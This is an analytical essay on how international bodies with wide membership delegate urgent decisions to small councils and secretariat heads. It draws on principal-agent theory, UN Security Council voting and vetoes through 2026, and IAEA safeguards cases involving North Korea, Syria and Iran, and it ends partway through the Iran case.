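# Delegating Urgent Decisions to Small Executive Organs in International Regimes with Wide Membership

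## Why large memberships leave urgent decisions to a few

International organisations with close to 200 member states usually work on three levels. The plenary, in which every member state sits, typically holds one regular session a year, adopts the budget and settles general policy. Between sessions, a small council of member states, called a board in some organisations, decides for all members. The head of the secretariat, whose title may be Director General or Managing Director, runs the permanent staff. When a decision is needed within days, the council or the head of the secretariat nearly always makes it.

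| Organisation | Plenary | Council | Head of the secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations (UN) | General Assembly, 193 states | Security Council, 15 | Secretary-General |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | General Conference, about 180 | Board of Governors, 35 | Director General |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Conference of the States Parties, 193 | Executive Council, 41 | Director-General |
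| World Health Organization (WHO) | World Health Assembly, just over 190 | Executive Board, 34 | Director-General |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Board of Governors, 191 | Executive Board, 25 | Managing Director |

The name "Board of Governors" refers to the council at the IAEA but to the plenary at the IMF. Roughly one member in five sits on the council of the IAEA, the OPCW or the WHO, compared with one in thirteen at the UN. The UN began in 1945 with 51 members and a Security Council of 11, also about one in five. The Council grew to 15 in 1965 and has stayed that size while UN membership has risen to 193. At the IMF, every member has some voice on the Executive Board, because most of the 25 directors speak for a group of countries and cast that group's votes together.

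### Why a plenary is slow

Notice periods are the most visible cause of delay. The rules of the World Health Assembly require the Director-General to send notices sixty days before a regular session and thirty days before a special one, so that governments have time to choose delegates and study the papers. Organisations can shorten such periods. The UN General Assembly can open an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council asked for a session on 27 February 2022 and the Assembly met the next day, but it did not vote until 2 March, after three days of speeches.

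The list of speakers grows with the membership. If each delegate speaks for five minutes, 193 delegates need a little over sixteen hours, or nearly three days at the UN's usual six hours of meetings a day. Fifteen delegates need an hour and a quarter.

Instructions from capitals are harder to speed up. On important matters, governments want to see the text before their delegates vote. The foreign ministry may have to consult the ministries of health, trade or defence, and an amendment can require another round of consultation. Small states often have only a few diplomats in Vienna or The Hague, or none. Council members need instructions too, but fewer governments are involved, and the UN Charter requires each member of the Security Council to keep a representative at headquarters at all times.

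Plenaries also prefer to adopt texts by consensus, partly because a government that joined in a decision is more likely to carry it out. Fifteen delegations form 105 pairs that may disagree, compared with 18,528 pairs among 193 delegations. Regional groups negotiate as blocs, which greatly reduces the number of pairs in practice, but each group must agree internally before it can talk to the others.

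### Delegation and its risks

The drafters of the UN Charter gave speed as their reason for setting up a small organ. In Article 24(1) the members confer on the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security "in order to ensure prompt and effective action", and agree that the Council acts on their behalf. Jost Delbrück held that the Charter itself created the Council's enforcement powers, so the members never delegated them. Sarooshi (2003), in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers*, finds this too formalistic, arguing that the powers pass through the Charter but come from the member states acting together. This disagreement bears on whether the members share responsibility for what the organisation does.

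Political scientists describe the same relation as one between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can revoke. A principal must therefore both grant the authority and be able to take it back. The US Congress becomes the president's principal when it authorises the president to write environmental regulations on its behalf and keeps the right to withdraw that authority. Its power to remove a president by impeachment is not enough on its own.

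The five organisations differ a good deal by this strict test. The chemical weapons treaty makes the OPCW's Executive Council responsible to the Conference of the States Parties, so the Conference looks like a principal in the full sense. The General Assembly has no such authority over the Security Council. Members could take away the Security Council's powers only by amending the Charter, and an amendment needs ratification by all five of the Council's permanent members.

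A principal fears agency slack, which Hawkins and colleagues define as independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. Slack can be shirking, when the agent makes too little effort, or slippage, when the agent shifts policy towards its own preferences. A council could shirk by failing to meet about an outbreak, or cause slippage by using the outbreak to retaliate against a trading rival. Screening, monitoring and sanctioning an agent also take effort, and the principal has to weigh that effort and the losses from slack against the benefits of delegating. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less often when their preferences differ more, or when voting rules fail to match the distribution of power.

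An organ built for speed can hold wide powers under tight control, or narrow powers that nobody monitors. Discretion here means the leeway that the principal deliberately grants by setting a goal and leaving the method open. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once all the controls are in place. The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

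The agent usually knows more than the principal. *The Bureaucracy*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Magazinnik, distinguishes two problems this can cause. In moral hazard, the agent behaves badly after taking the job, as a driver may grow reckless after buying insurance. In adverse selection, the wrong people seek the job. The notes also summarise a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which public servants are either "slackers", who come for the salary, or "zealots", who care about policy. Only zealots acquire expertise, and only if the principal rewards them with discretion. If that holds for international secretariats, the officials who know enough to act fast will tend to have strong views of their own. However, the model assumes that private employers pay better than the state, which fits a well-paid international post less well than a job in Washington.

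For these reasons, control depends on information. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) concluded that legislators who delegate to experts avoid abdication only if they can learn what the experts did. Urgency makes this harder, since members often see the evidence only after the agent has acted on it. The comparative evidence on when agents drift is thin but useful. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) covers sixteen UN institutions and identifies two routes to slack. In both, staffing rules favour the agent, which also has either wide access to third parties or extensive delegated authority and a vague mandate. Sixteen cases can show which conditions occur together, but they are weak evidence of how often slack occurs.

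Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, raises a more basic objection to the whole scheme. States may pool authority in a body of their own representatives that can outvote some of them, or they may delegate it to officials who represent no state. A council pools authority, so some of the principals are also part of the agent. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that in the euro crisis the European Central Bank stretched its mandate by acting as lender of last resort to governments and attaching conditions to its help, and that most eurozone governments, including Germany's, supported this behind the scenes. On this account, the conflict was between the bank and the powerful states, which held authority, and those who had to obey. The objection has force for any small council, because a control that works for the membership as a whole may do nothing for the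 minority of states on which an emergency measure falls.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), the best-known account of how a principal monitors its agents, distinguishes two methods of oversight by the US Congress. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by holding hearings, reading documents, commissioning studies and sending people into the field. In a fire alarm system, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, then waits for them to complain. Members of Congress want credit from voters and no blame, so they should prefer alarms, which require little effort from them and draw their attention to matters that voters care about. A legislature that seems to neglect its agencies may therefore control them fairly well. Rachel Potter, whose criticism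 Magazinnik also summarises, replies that the relation is less hierarchical, because agencies respond to the procedures that their principals set and can use rules to their own advantage.

Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, applies the distinction to treaties. Raustiala's example of a patrol is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a central authority inspects the members and bears the cost of searching. The North American Agreement on Environmental Cooperation, a side agreement to the NAFTA trade treaty, uses an alarm. Any resident of Canada, Mexico or the United States can allege that one of the three governments is failing to enforce its environmental law. The secretariat screens each complaint, but two of the three environment ministers must agree before it may compile a factual record, and a further vote decides whether the record is published. From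 1995 until Raustiala wrote, 43 complaints had led to nine completed records. Raustiala notes that states often avoid alarms altogether because private complaints start processes that governments find hard to control.

Patrols and alarms both supply information, and a treaty must settle separately what happens once it arrives. The plenary can also use them to monitor its own council or head of secretariat. There, alarms work better for errors that outsiders notice. A state harmed by a mistaken emergency measure knows it at once and has good reason to protest. But when an official fails to act on a confidential warning, perhaps nobody outside the organization knows, and only a patrol, such as a regular audit of the files, is likely to reveal the failure.

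### Delay, haste and the Roman dictatorship

These arrangements involve a trade-off between delay and hasty mistakes. While delegates wait for instructions, a disease can cross a border or a government can move the material that inspectors wanted to see. A hasty mistake harms the state it affects and makes it harder for the organ to convince others of its next warning. Rules that make action easier reduce the harm from delay but increase the harm from mistakes. A designer who can estimate both harms can quantify the trade-off.

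Acting quickly and waiting often harm different states. During the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, Kreuder-Sonnen recounts, the WHO issued travel warnings for affected regions without prior authorisation from its members. The places it named lost visitors, while the benefit of slower spread went largely to others. It also matters whether members can reverse the measure. A government can recover from a two-week halt in deliveries, particularly with compensation, but members cannot undo an air strike by voting. An international regime for advanced AI chips would face the same problem, since a buyer can resell a shipment long before 190 governments agree on a response, and a wrongful halt would hurt an innocent customer.

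The oldest well-known model for delegating urgent decisions comes from the Roman Republic. Two consuls led the state and each could block the other, which guarded against tyranny but made it harder to respond to an invasion. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), treat the Roman dictatorship as the classical model of emergency power. When the Senate judged that there was an emergency, it called for a dictator, and a consul named one. The dictator held sweeping powers for at most six months to end the danger and restore the normal order. The senators who declared the emergency did not hold these powers themselves, and the dictator could not extend his own term. In Livy's account, the dictator Cincinnatus defeated the enemy and resigned on the sixteenth day.

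The Roman dictatorship fits this model imperfectly. A chapter in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls it "widely cited but ill understood" and rejects the idea of a clean switch from normal rule to exception, since even extreme emergency powers never leave a state wholly subject to one person's will. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, also contests the common belief about the dictator's powers. The time limit eventually failed when Sulla took the office without a fixed term in 82 BC and Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Kreuder-Sonnen finds that the emergency powers of international organisations likewise tend to become permanent. Still, separating those who declare an emergency from those who wield emergency powers remains a useful standard. Some modern bodies don't meet it, including the Security Council, which both determines that a threat to the peace exists and decides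 what to do about it.

### Five questions

Any grant of emergency power has to settle five matters:

- Who sits on the organ that decides? Rome chose one man. A council has to share out a few seats among many states, and those left outside may be the ones that a measure hits.
- Who can start action? The right may belong to any member, to a group of members or to the head of the secretariat. It usually depends on a trigger, the fact or finding that allows the use of the power.
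- Which votes start or stop action? Under an approval rule nothing happens unless enough members vote for it. Under a blocking rule action goes ahead unless enough members vote against it, so that an absent or undecided member no longer holds things up.
- How long does a measure last? If it lapses by itself, its supporters have to gather the votes to renew it. If it runs until somebody repeals it, that burden falls on its opponents.
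- Who can undo it? The organ that acted may be able to reverse itself, or the plenary or a court may have the last word, provided that they can find out what happened.

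## A small council that acts for all members: the UN Security Council

Most of the rules for the UN Security Council on these five matters are in about a dozen short articles of the United Nations Charter. They were partly a reaction to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The League's council generally needed unanimity, and each League member judged for itself whether it had to apply sanctions. The Charter's drafters kept the small organ but changed how it votes and whom it binds.

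### From finding a threat to using force

Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility, which saves time because the members have consented in advance and the Council needs no new mandate when a crisis breaks out. White, in *The Relationship Between the UN Security Council and General Assembly*, stresses the word "primary". The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that this responsibility is not exclusive, so the General Assembly has a secondary role, for example through the Uniting for Peace procedure when a veto blocks the Council.

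Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. A Council decision binds all 193 members at once, including the 178 that had no vote on it, whereas a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The General Assembly can only recommend enforcement measures. The Council can also make recommendations, so negotiators argue at length over whether the verbs in a resolution make it binding.

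The Council can meet at short notice because Article 28 requires every Council member to have a representative at UN headquarters at all times. Under the Council's rules of procedure, its monthly rotating president calls a meeting whenever a member asks for one, and Article 35 allows any UN member to bring a dispute to the Council. No state can veto a meeting, because procedural questions need only nine votes from any members. On 17 September 2026, when the Council took up the panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran, Russia objected that the agenda item no longer existed (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The meeting went ahead, and Russia had to veto the draft resolution instead.

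The Council's coercive powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter:

- Article 39 contains the trigger. The Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
- Article 40 allows provisional measures, such as a call for a ceasefire, before the Council decides on anything more. They leave the rights and claims of the parties untouched.
- Article 41 covers measures short of force. The Council can interrupt trade, transport and communications, or have members cut diplomatic relations.
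- Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces, if the Council considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate".

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. White cites the jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that the Council has full discretion to decide what counts as one. A breach of an arms control treaty does not always threaten the peace, and a state can threaten the peace without breaking any treaty. The Council can therefore act without a finding by a court or an inspector, as long as it has enough votes. The wording of Article 42 saves more time by letting the Council use force without first trying sanctions.

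Under Article 43, members were to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's call, but none ever did. The Council instead authorises willing states to use force, so the speed of any military action depends on them.

### Nine votes and no veto

Article 27 gives each member one vote. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since its early years, the Council has allowed a text to pass when a permanent member abstains, although a literal reading of the article would not. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. On 24 February 2025, a US draft on Ukraine passed with ten votes while the five European members, including France and the United Kingdom, abstained, according to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast*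 (2025). The practice helps the Council to act quickly, because a permanent member with doubts can let a text through without endorsing it.

A text needs yes votes from nine of the 15 members, so even one that all five permanent members support needs four of the ten elected members. Seven elected members can therefore defeat a text by abstaining. In March 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain wanted explicit approval for war in Iraq. They could count on Bulgaria but did not find the other five votes among six undecided elected members, and they withdrew their draft. France had also threatened a veto.

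Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured the gap in voting power between permanent and elected members in 1954. In their index, members join the supporters of a text one at a time in random order, and a member's power is the probability that its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. In the Council of that time, which had 11 seats, the five permanent members held 98.7 per cent of the power. In a Council of 15, an elected member is decisive only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members have joined before it. The probability of this is C(9,3) × 8! × 6! / 15!, or about 0.19 per cent. The ten elected members together therefore hold 1.9 per cent of the power and the permanent members 98.1 per cent.

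The index overstates the difference because it treats every abstention as a refusal and every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely. The Ukraine resolution of February 2025 passed with ten votes, from three permanent and seven elected members, and would have failed if two of those seven had abstained.

### Ten elected seats

The General Assembly elects the ten other members by a two-thirds majority for two-year terms, five of them each year, and a retiring member cannot stand again immediately. The seats follow the UN's regional groups:

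| Regional group | UN members | Elected seats | Permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | none |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 2 | China |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 2 | none |
| Western Europe and others, with the United States | 29 | 2 | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | Russia |

By custom, an Arab state holds one of the African and Asian seats. Bahrain holds it in 2026. Including permanent seats, the Western group has five seats for 29 states, and Africa has three for 54.

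This distribution dates from the enlargement of 1965. The original Council had six elected members, and an informal agreement gave two of these seats to Latin America and one each to Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the British Commonwealth. As colonies became independent, African and Asian states came to outnumber the others in the Assembly, and in December 1963 the Assembly voted to add four elected seats and to reserve five of the ten for Africa and Asia. Among the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taipei, voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by August 1965.

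Enlarging the Council changed the threshold for adopting a resolution from seven votes of 11 to nine of 15, a slightly smaller share. The permanent members now needed the votes of four elected members to pass a text, up from two. Nine of the ten elected members can also adopt a resolution on their own if all the permanent members abstain, which the old Council's six elected members were too few to do. Enlargement therefore gave smaller states more say but left the veto unchanged.

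### Quick decisions and blocked ones

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The same day, the Council adopted Resolution 660, which found a breach of the peace and, under Articles 39 and 40, demanded that Iraq withdraw. Resolution 661 imposed a trade embargo four days later. On 29 November, Resolution 678 authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The Council moved through the whole of Chapter VII in under four months, but it acted much more slowly when states had to commit troops.

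The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council condemned them. On 28 September it adopted Resolution 1373, which obliges every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Many of these duties came from a treaty on terrorist financing that the Assembly had adopted in December 1999. Only four states had ratified that treaty by the time of the attacks, but 17 days later the Council made much of its content binding on all states.

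Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Council voted on a draft resolution condemning the invasion the next day, about as fast as it had acted over Kuwait. Eleven members voted in favour and Russia vetoed it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions on peaceful settlement, and Russia did not regard itself as bound. Russia also held the Council's presidency that month.

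| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1990 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | 14–0–0, Yemen not voting | Resolution 660 |
| 28 September 2001 | Terrorism | 15–0–0 | Resolution 1373 |
| 25 February 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 11–1–3 | Russian veto |
| 4 June 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14–1–0 | US veto |
| 18 September 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14–1–0 | US veto |
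| 11 March 2026 | Iran's strikes on its Gulf neighbours | 13–0–2 | Resolution 2817 |
| 7 April 2026 | Shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11–2–2 | Chinese and Russian vetoes |
| 17 September 2026 | Panel on Iran sanctions | 11–2–2 | Chinese and Russian vetoes |
| 30 October 2026 | Western Sahara, US draft | 11–1–3 | Russian veto |
| 30 October 2026 | Western Sahara, Russian draft | 3–1–11 | Too few votes |

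Each of the six vetoed drafts received at least two more votes than it needed. All ten elected members jointly proposed the two drafts on Gaza, as they had first done in 2024 for a resolution demanding a ceasefire during Ramadan. Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025) reports that the Council first met on Gaza on 8 October 2023, one day after the Hamas attack on Israel. The Ramadan resolution did not pass until late March 2024.

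The vote on Hormuz followed a long effort to avoid a veto. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran all but closed the strait, through which a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Bahrain's first draft would have authorised states to use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open. Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*, report that Bahrain limited the authorisation to defensive means and then dropped it, leaving a text that only encouraged states to coordinate their protection of ships. They doubt that the final version would have affected the war. Kuwait told the General Assembly that the talks had taken nearly three weeks and six versions (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026).

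In the same Assembly debate, which a 2022 rule requires after every veto, Russia argued that the text would still have given "carte blanche" for further attacks on Iran. It added that the United States and Iran had announced a ceasefire shortly after the vote. The timing does not prove that the veto helped, since the vote also came hours before a deadline President Trump had set for strikes on Iranian power plants. Still, blocking a decision may prevent a mistake as well as cause a delay.

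Deadlock in the Council ended the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The UN had kept peacekeepers there since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum on the territory's future. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reports that the US draft would have ended the mission in April 2027 and replaced it with a political one, while the Russian draft would have extended it for a year. Both drafts failed, and the mandate ran out the next day, 31 October 2026. With 11 members abstaining, the Russian draft fell six votes short of the nine it needed, so the United States did not need its veto to block it.

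Veto counts understate deadlock in the Council because many drafts never reach a vote. Vetoes fell from eight in 2024 to four in 2025, yet the Council adopted only 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025). China and Russia resisted a draft on Myanmar for months, and members agreed on only one press statement. Myanmar's delegate later told the Assembly that "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council, according to a United Nations account of the 2026 debate. In January 2026, an emergency meeting on the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, also ended without a resolution (CIVICUS Lens, *UN Security Council*).

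The figures from Security Council Report also show that presidential and press statements, which need the agreement of all 15 members, have fallen more sharply than resolutions, which need nine votes. The Council adopted about 59 resolutions a year from 2014 to 2023 and about a quarter fewer in 2025. Press statements fell by about 60 per cent, from an average of 88 a year in 2013–2022 to 34, and presidential statements fell by a similar share, from 22 a year in 2011–2020 to eight. Part of the difference may come from expiring mandates, which force the Council to vote, but the pattern is what one would expect if disagreement among members blocks unanimous decisions first.

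Disagreement can delay even routine decisions. The members did not agree on who should chair the sanctions committees until 29 May 2025, nearly five months into the year. Until then, each month's president handled urgent business, provided that no other member objected.

In both 1990 and 2022, the Council had 15 members, the same rules and the same permanent seats, and it voted within about a day. Its small size let it meet quickly but did not reconcile the permanent members, whose agreement determined whether the vote led to action. Security Council Report's *SCR Annual Report 2025* describes the same pattern on a larger scale, with many more unscheduled meetings in 2025 but longer negotiations. A small council without vetoes would avoid the worst deadlocks, but it would have to persuade the most powerful states to obey decisions they had opposed.

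### Acting for states that did not choose it

Article 23 of the UN Charter names the five permanent members, so they are not elected. It still lists the Soviet Union and the Republic of China. About 140 of today's UN members joined after 1945 and had to accept the list as it stood. They can vote for the other ten Council members, but those members cannot stand for immediate re-election, so voters have little power over them once they are elected. Under Article 31, the Council may invite a state whose interests are specially affected to take part in a discussion, but not to vote.

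The dispute intensified when the Council began to make general law. Unlike the sanctions on Iraq, which addressed one state and one crisis, Resolution 1373 applied to all states and had no end date. Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, also applies to all states indefinitely. It forbids states to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass laws and maintain export controls to prevent it. The US president had asked for such a resolution seven months earlier, so urgency was a weaker justification than it had been for Resolution 1373 in 2001. The Council set up the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 for at most two years, but has since extended it until 2032.

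Gowlland Debbas, in *Accountability of the Security Council*, distinguishes these resolutions from the Council's ordinary enforcement powers, which cover binding but temporary decisions in a particular crisis. A treaty cannot normally create duties for a state that has not accepted it, and the Council appears to bypass that principle when it legislates. Nor do the acts of 15 states amount to the general practice from which customary law arises. Defenders can reply that every member accepted Article 25 when it joined and that the discretion in Article 39 extends to lasting threats. White takes a position between these two, reading Article 24 to mean that if the Council acts on the members' behalf, it has obligations to them and must respect the purposes of the Charter, which include human rights.

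Despite the objections, the Council's lawmaking became normal, according to Kreuder-Sonnen's essay for E-International Relations, *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*. The essay compares it with the blacklists of terror suspects that the Council expanded after 2001. Most permanent members wanted to keep both, but the Council had to grant the people on the blacklists better procedural rights, partly because of court rulings.

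Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to how well each side could argue its case on whether the measures were proportionate. In the 2004 debates on weapons of mass destruction, supporters could point to a threat that most governments still took seriously and to the fact that the new duties fell on states. They dismissed worries about the Charter as "legal niceties". The blacklists froze the assets of named people who had no legal remedy, and the sense of crisis had faded by the time the dispute peaked. Because most permanent members took the same side in both cases, their power alone cannot explain the two outcomes. Governments that object only on grounds of sovereignty may therefore find it hard to reverse an emergency power.

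The best-known political defence of the Council rests on the reassurance it provides rather than on representation. In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, Voeten (2005) asks why governments since the Gulf War of 1991 have behaved as if failing to win the Council's approval for the use of force would harm them. Voeten argues that governments and citizens look to the Council for political reassurance about the consequences of a military venture, not for an independent legal or moral judgment.

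On this account, the Council's approval reflects a bargain among the great powers. If states that could have objected let an intervention through, others can infer that it does not cross a line they ought to defend. A refusal gives many governments a common signal to resist or at least withhold help. The permanent seats are then useful because their holders are powerful and often rivals. Approval from 15 states with similar views, however fairly elected, would reassure the rest much less.

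The argument is persuasive for the use of force but harder to apply to Resolutions 1373 and 1540, because agreement among the great powers on duties for everybody else does not show that those duties are harmless to others. The bargain also depends on states keeping to the terms of the approval. In March 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, including those of China and Russia. Russia told the Assembly in April 2026 that a broad interpretation of that resolution had led to "monstrous consequences", and gave this as a reason for its veto on Hormuz.

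## The head of a secretariat as first mover: the IAEA and the WHO

Any member state can bring a crisis before the Security Council, and Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General do the same. Secretaries-General have rarely used it. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the draft resolution that followed. The heads of the IAEA and the WHO play a larger part in emergencies, because their staff collect and assess the evidence.

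The IAEA's Director General can raise the alarm and request access to a suspect site, but a Board of 35 states decides whether a government has broken its obligations. The WHO's Director-General alone decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after hearing experts whose advice is not binding. However, a WHO declaration leads only to recommendations, while a demand from the IAEA Board can bind the state concerned.

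### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Each state signs its own agreement, but nearly all the agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model that the IAEA published in 1972. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes the procedure for breaches in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute. It has five main steps:

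1. Inspectors who find a mismatch between a state's accounts and the material on site first ask the state to explain it. If the mismatch involves a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, they report it to the Director General. For plutonium, the threshold is 8 kilograms.
2. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the organisation's founding treaty, the Director General must pass a report of non-compliance on to the Board. Rule 8(a) of the Board's rules of procedure adds a duty to bring to it "as a matter of urgency any fact which may require its intervention".
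3. The Director General can ask for a special inspection, which goes beyond the places and information open to routine inspectors. Paragraph 73 of the model agreement allows one if the state's information is not adequate for the IAEA to do its work. Under paragraph 77, the two sides must consult at once, and inspectors need the state's agreement for the extra access.
4. If the state refuses, the Board can decide under paragraph 18 that its cooperation is "essential and urgent". The state must then act without delay, even if it has started a formal dispute about the agreement.
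5. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Paragraph 19 also allows a report when the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, once the state has had a reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

Paragraph 19 lets the Board act quickly because it does not require proof that a state has diverted material. If a state keeps inspectors out, that may be sufficient grounds for a report. Under paragraph 18, a government also cannot delay action by going to arbitration.

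Article VII of the IAEA Statute places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, the agency's plenary. Article VII forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency, so the Board as a whole can direct the Director General but a single government cannot.

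Hibbs (2011), in *Reporting to the Board of Governors*, reads the rules as largely letting the Director General decide whether to report anything. The word "shall" in Rule 8(a) suggests a duty to report, but the Director General judges which facts may need the Board's attention, so the two readings differ little in practice. Rule 15 offers some protection against a Director General who stays silent, because any IAEA member can have an item placed on the Board's provisional agenda.

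The outgoing Board designates 13 of the 35 members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two years. The Board usually meets five times a year and can hold special sessions. No state has a veto, and most decisions need only a majority of the members voting yes or no. Security Council decisions need yes votes from 60 per cent of members, which would be 21 votes on the IAEA Board. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 with 17 votes and Iran in June 2025 with 19, so both findings would have failed under that threshold.

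The Board can also cut off IAEA assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, or have a member's privileges suspended. But it cannot physically stop a diversion, so its main tool is the report to the Security Council. Under Article XII.C the Board "shall" report non-compliance, whereas under paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement it "may" do so. In practice, according to UNIDIR, the Board decides for itself whether and when to report.

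### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not conclude a safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's laboratories could test this because one form of plutonium decays steadily into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was separated. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. The inspectors suspected that two undeclared sites held waste that could show whether the declaration was true.

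| Date | Step | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 1992 | The safeguards agreement enters into force | |
| 4 May 1992 | North Korea declares its nuclear material | |
| Summer 1992 | Sample results do not match the declaration | |
| Autumn 1992 | The IAEA gives North Korea several chances to explain | |
| 9 February 1993 | Director General Hans Blix requests a special inspection of the two sites | 0 |
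| 25 February 1993 | The Board finds access "essential and urgent" and asks for a new report within a month | 16 |
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT | 31 |
| 30 March 1993 | Blix cites North Korea for non-compliance | 49 |
| 1 April 1993 | The Board agrees by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, and refers the case | 51 |
| 11 May 1993 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with 2 abstentions | 91 |

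The IAEA negotiated with North Korea for about seven months between the first discrepancies and Blix's formal request. The Board then took about seven weeks to refer the case to the Security Council. Hibbs recounts that Blix had prepared for this by warning North Korea that a refusal would leave no alternative to a finding of non-compliance. The Board had also seen American satellite images of the two sites.

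The inspection never took place. Resolution 825 only called on North Korea to comply, and the country suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In spring 1994 it unloaded fuel from its reactor without letting the IAEA apply its usual checks, destroying evidence about the reactor's past. The Board responded in June by suspending most technical assistance, and North Korea left the IAEA within days. An agreement with the United States froze the programme that October.

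The second referral had even less effect in the short term. On 12 February 2003, after North Korea had expelled the inspectors and again declared that it was leaving the NPT, the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council did not impose sanctions under Article 41 of the Charter until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. The IAEA procedure worked as designed in both cases, but further action depended on the Council's permanent members.

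### Syria without a special inspection

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria in September 2007. Until April 2008, the United States did not share its evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor, so the IAEA started its investigation more than seven months after the bombing. Inspectors visited the site in June and found chemically processed uranium particles. Syria then refused to let them return or visit other locations that the IAEA wanted to see.

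Paragraph 73 seemed to apply, since Syria's explanations were not adequate. Neither Mohamed ElBaradei nor Yukiya Amano, who succeeded him as Director General in December 2009, requested a special inspection, though US officials publicly raised the idea in 2010. The Board could not agree on a response to the first written report, in November 2008, and adopted no resolution.

In May 2011, Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. According to Hibbs, "very likely" was the top grade on a scale that the safeguards department had adapted from intelligence analysis. The Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, almost three years after the inspectors' visit. The Security Council took no action. Inspectors did not take samples at three locations thought to be linked to the building until 2024, after talks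 in Damascus that March. In 2025, the government that had replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 agreed to further access.

A special inspection would probably not have got inspectors in earlier. Syria had cleared the ruins, and North Korea had already shown that a determined government could refuse one. But if Syria had refused in 2009, the Board could have voted on a simple breach without having to establish what the building had been. Of the eight safeguards cases that UNIDIR reviews, only Romania's in 1992 led to a special inspection, and Romania had asked for it. Heinonen suggests that long disuse may have raised the threshold for requesting one too high. Each time a Director General avoids requesting one, a later request looks more hostile.

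### Iran: 454 days from finding to referral

The first Iranian case also moved slowly. ElBaradei told the Board in March 2003 of concerns about Iran's undeclared activities. Reports later that year described Iran's "failures" without using the term non-compliance. The Board found non-compliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, but put off referral to the Security Council until February 2006. The Council made its first demands that July and later imposed sanctions.

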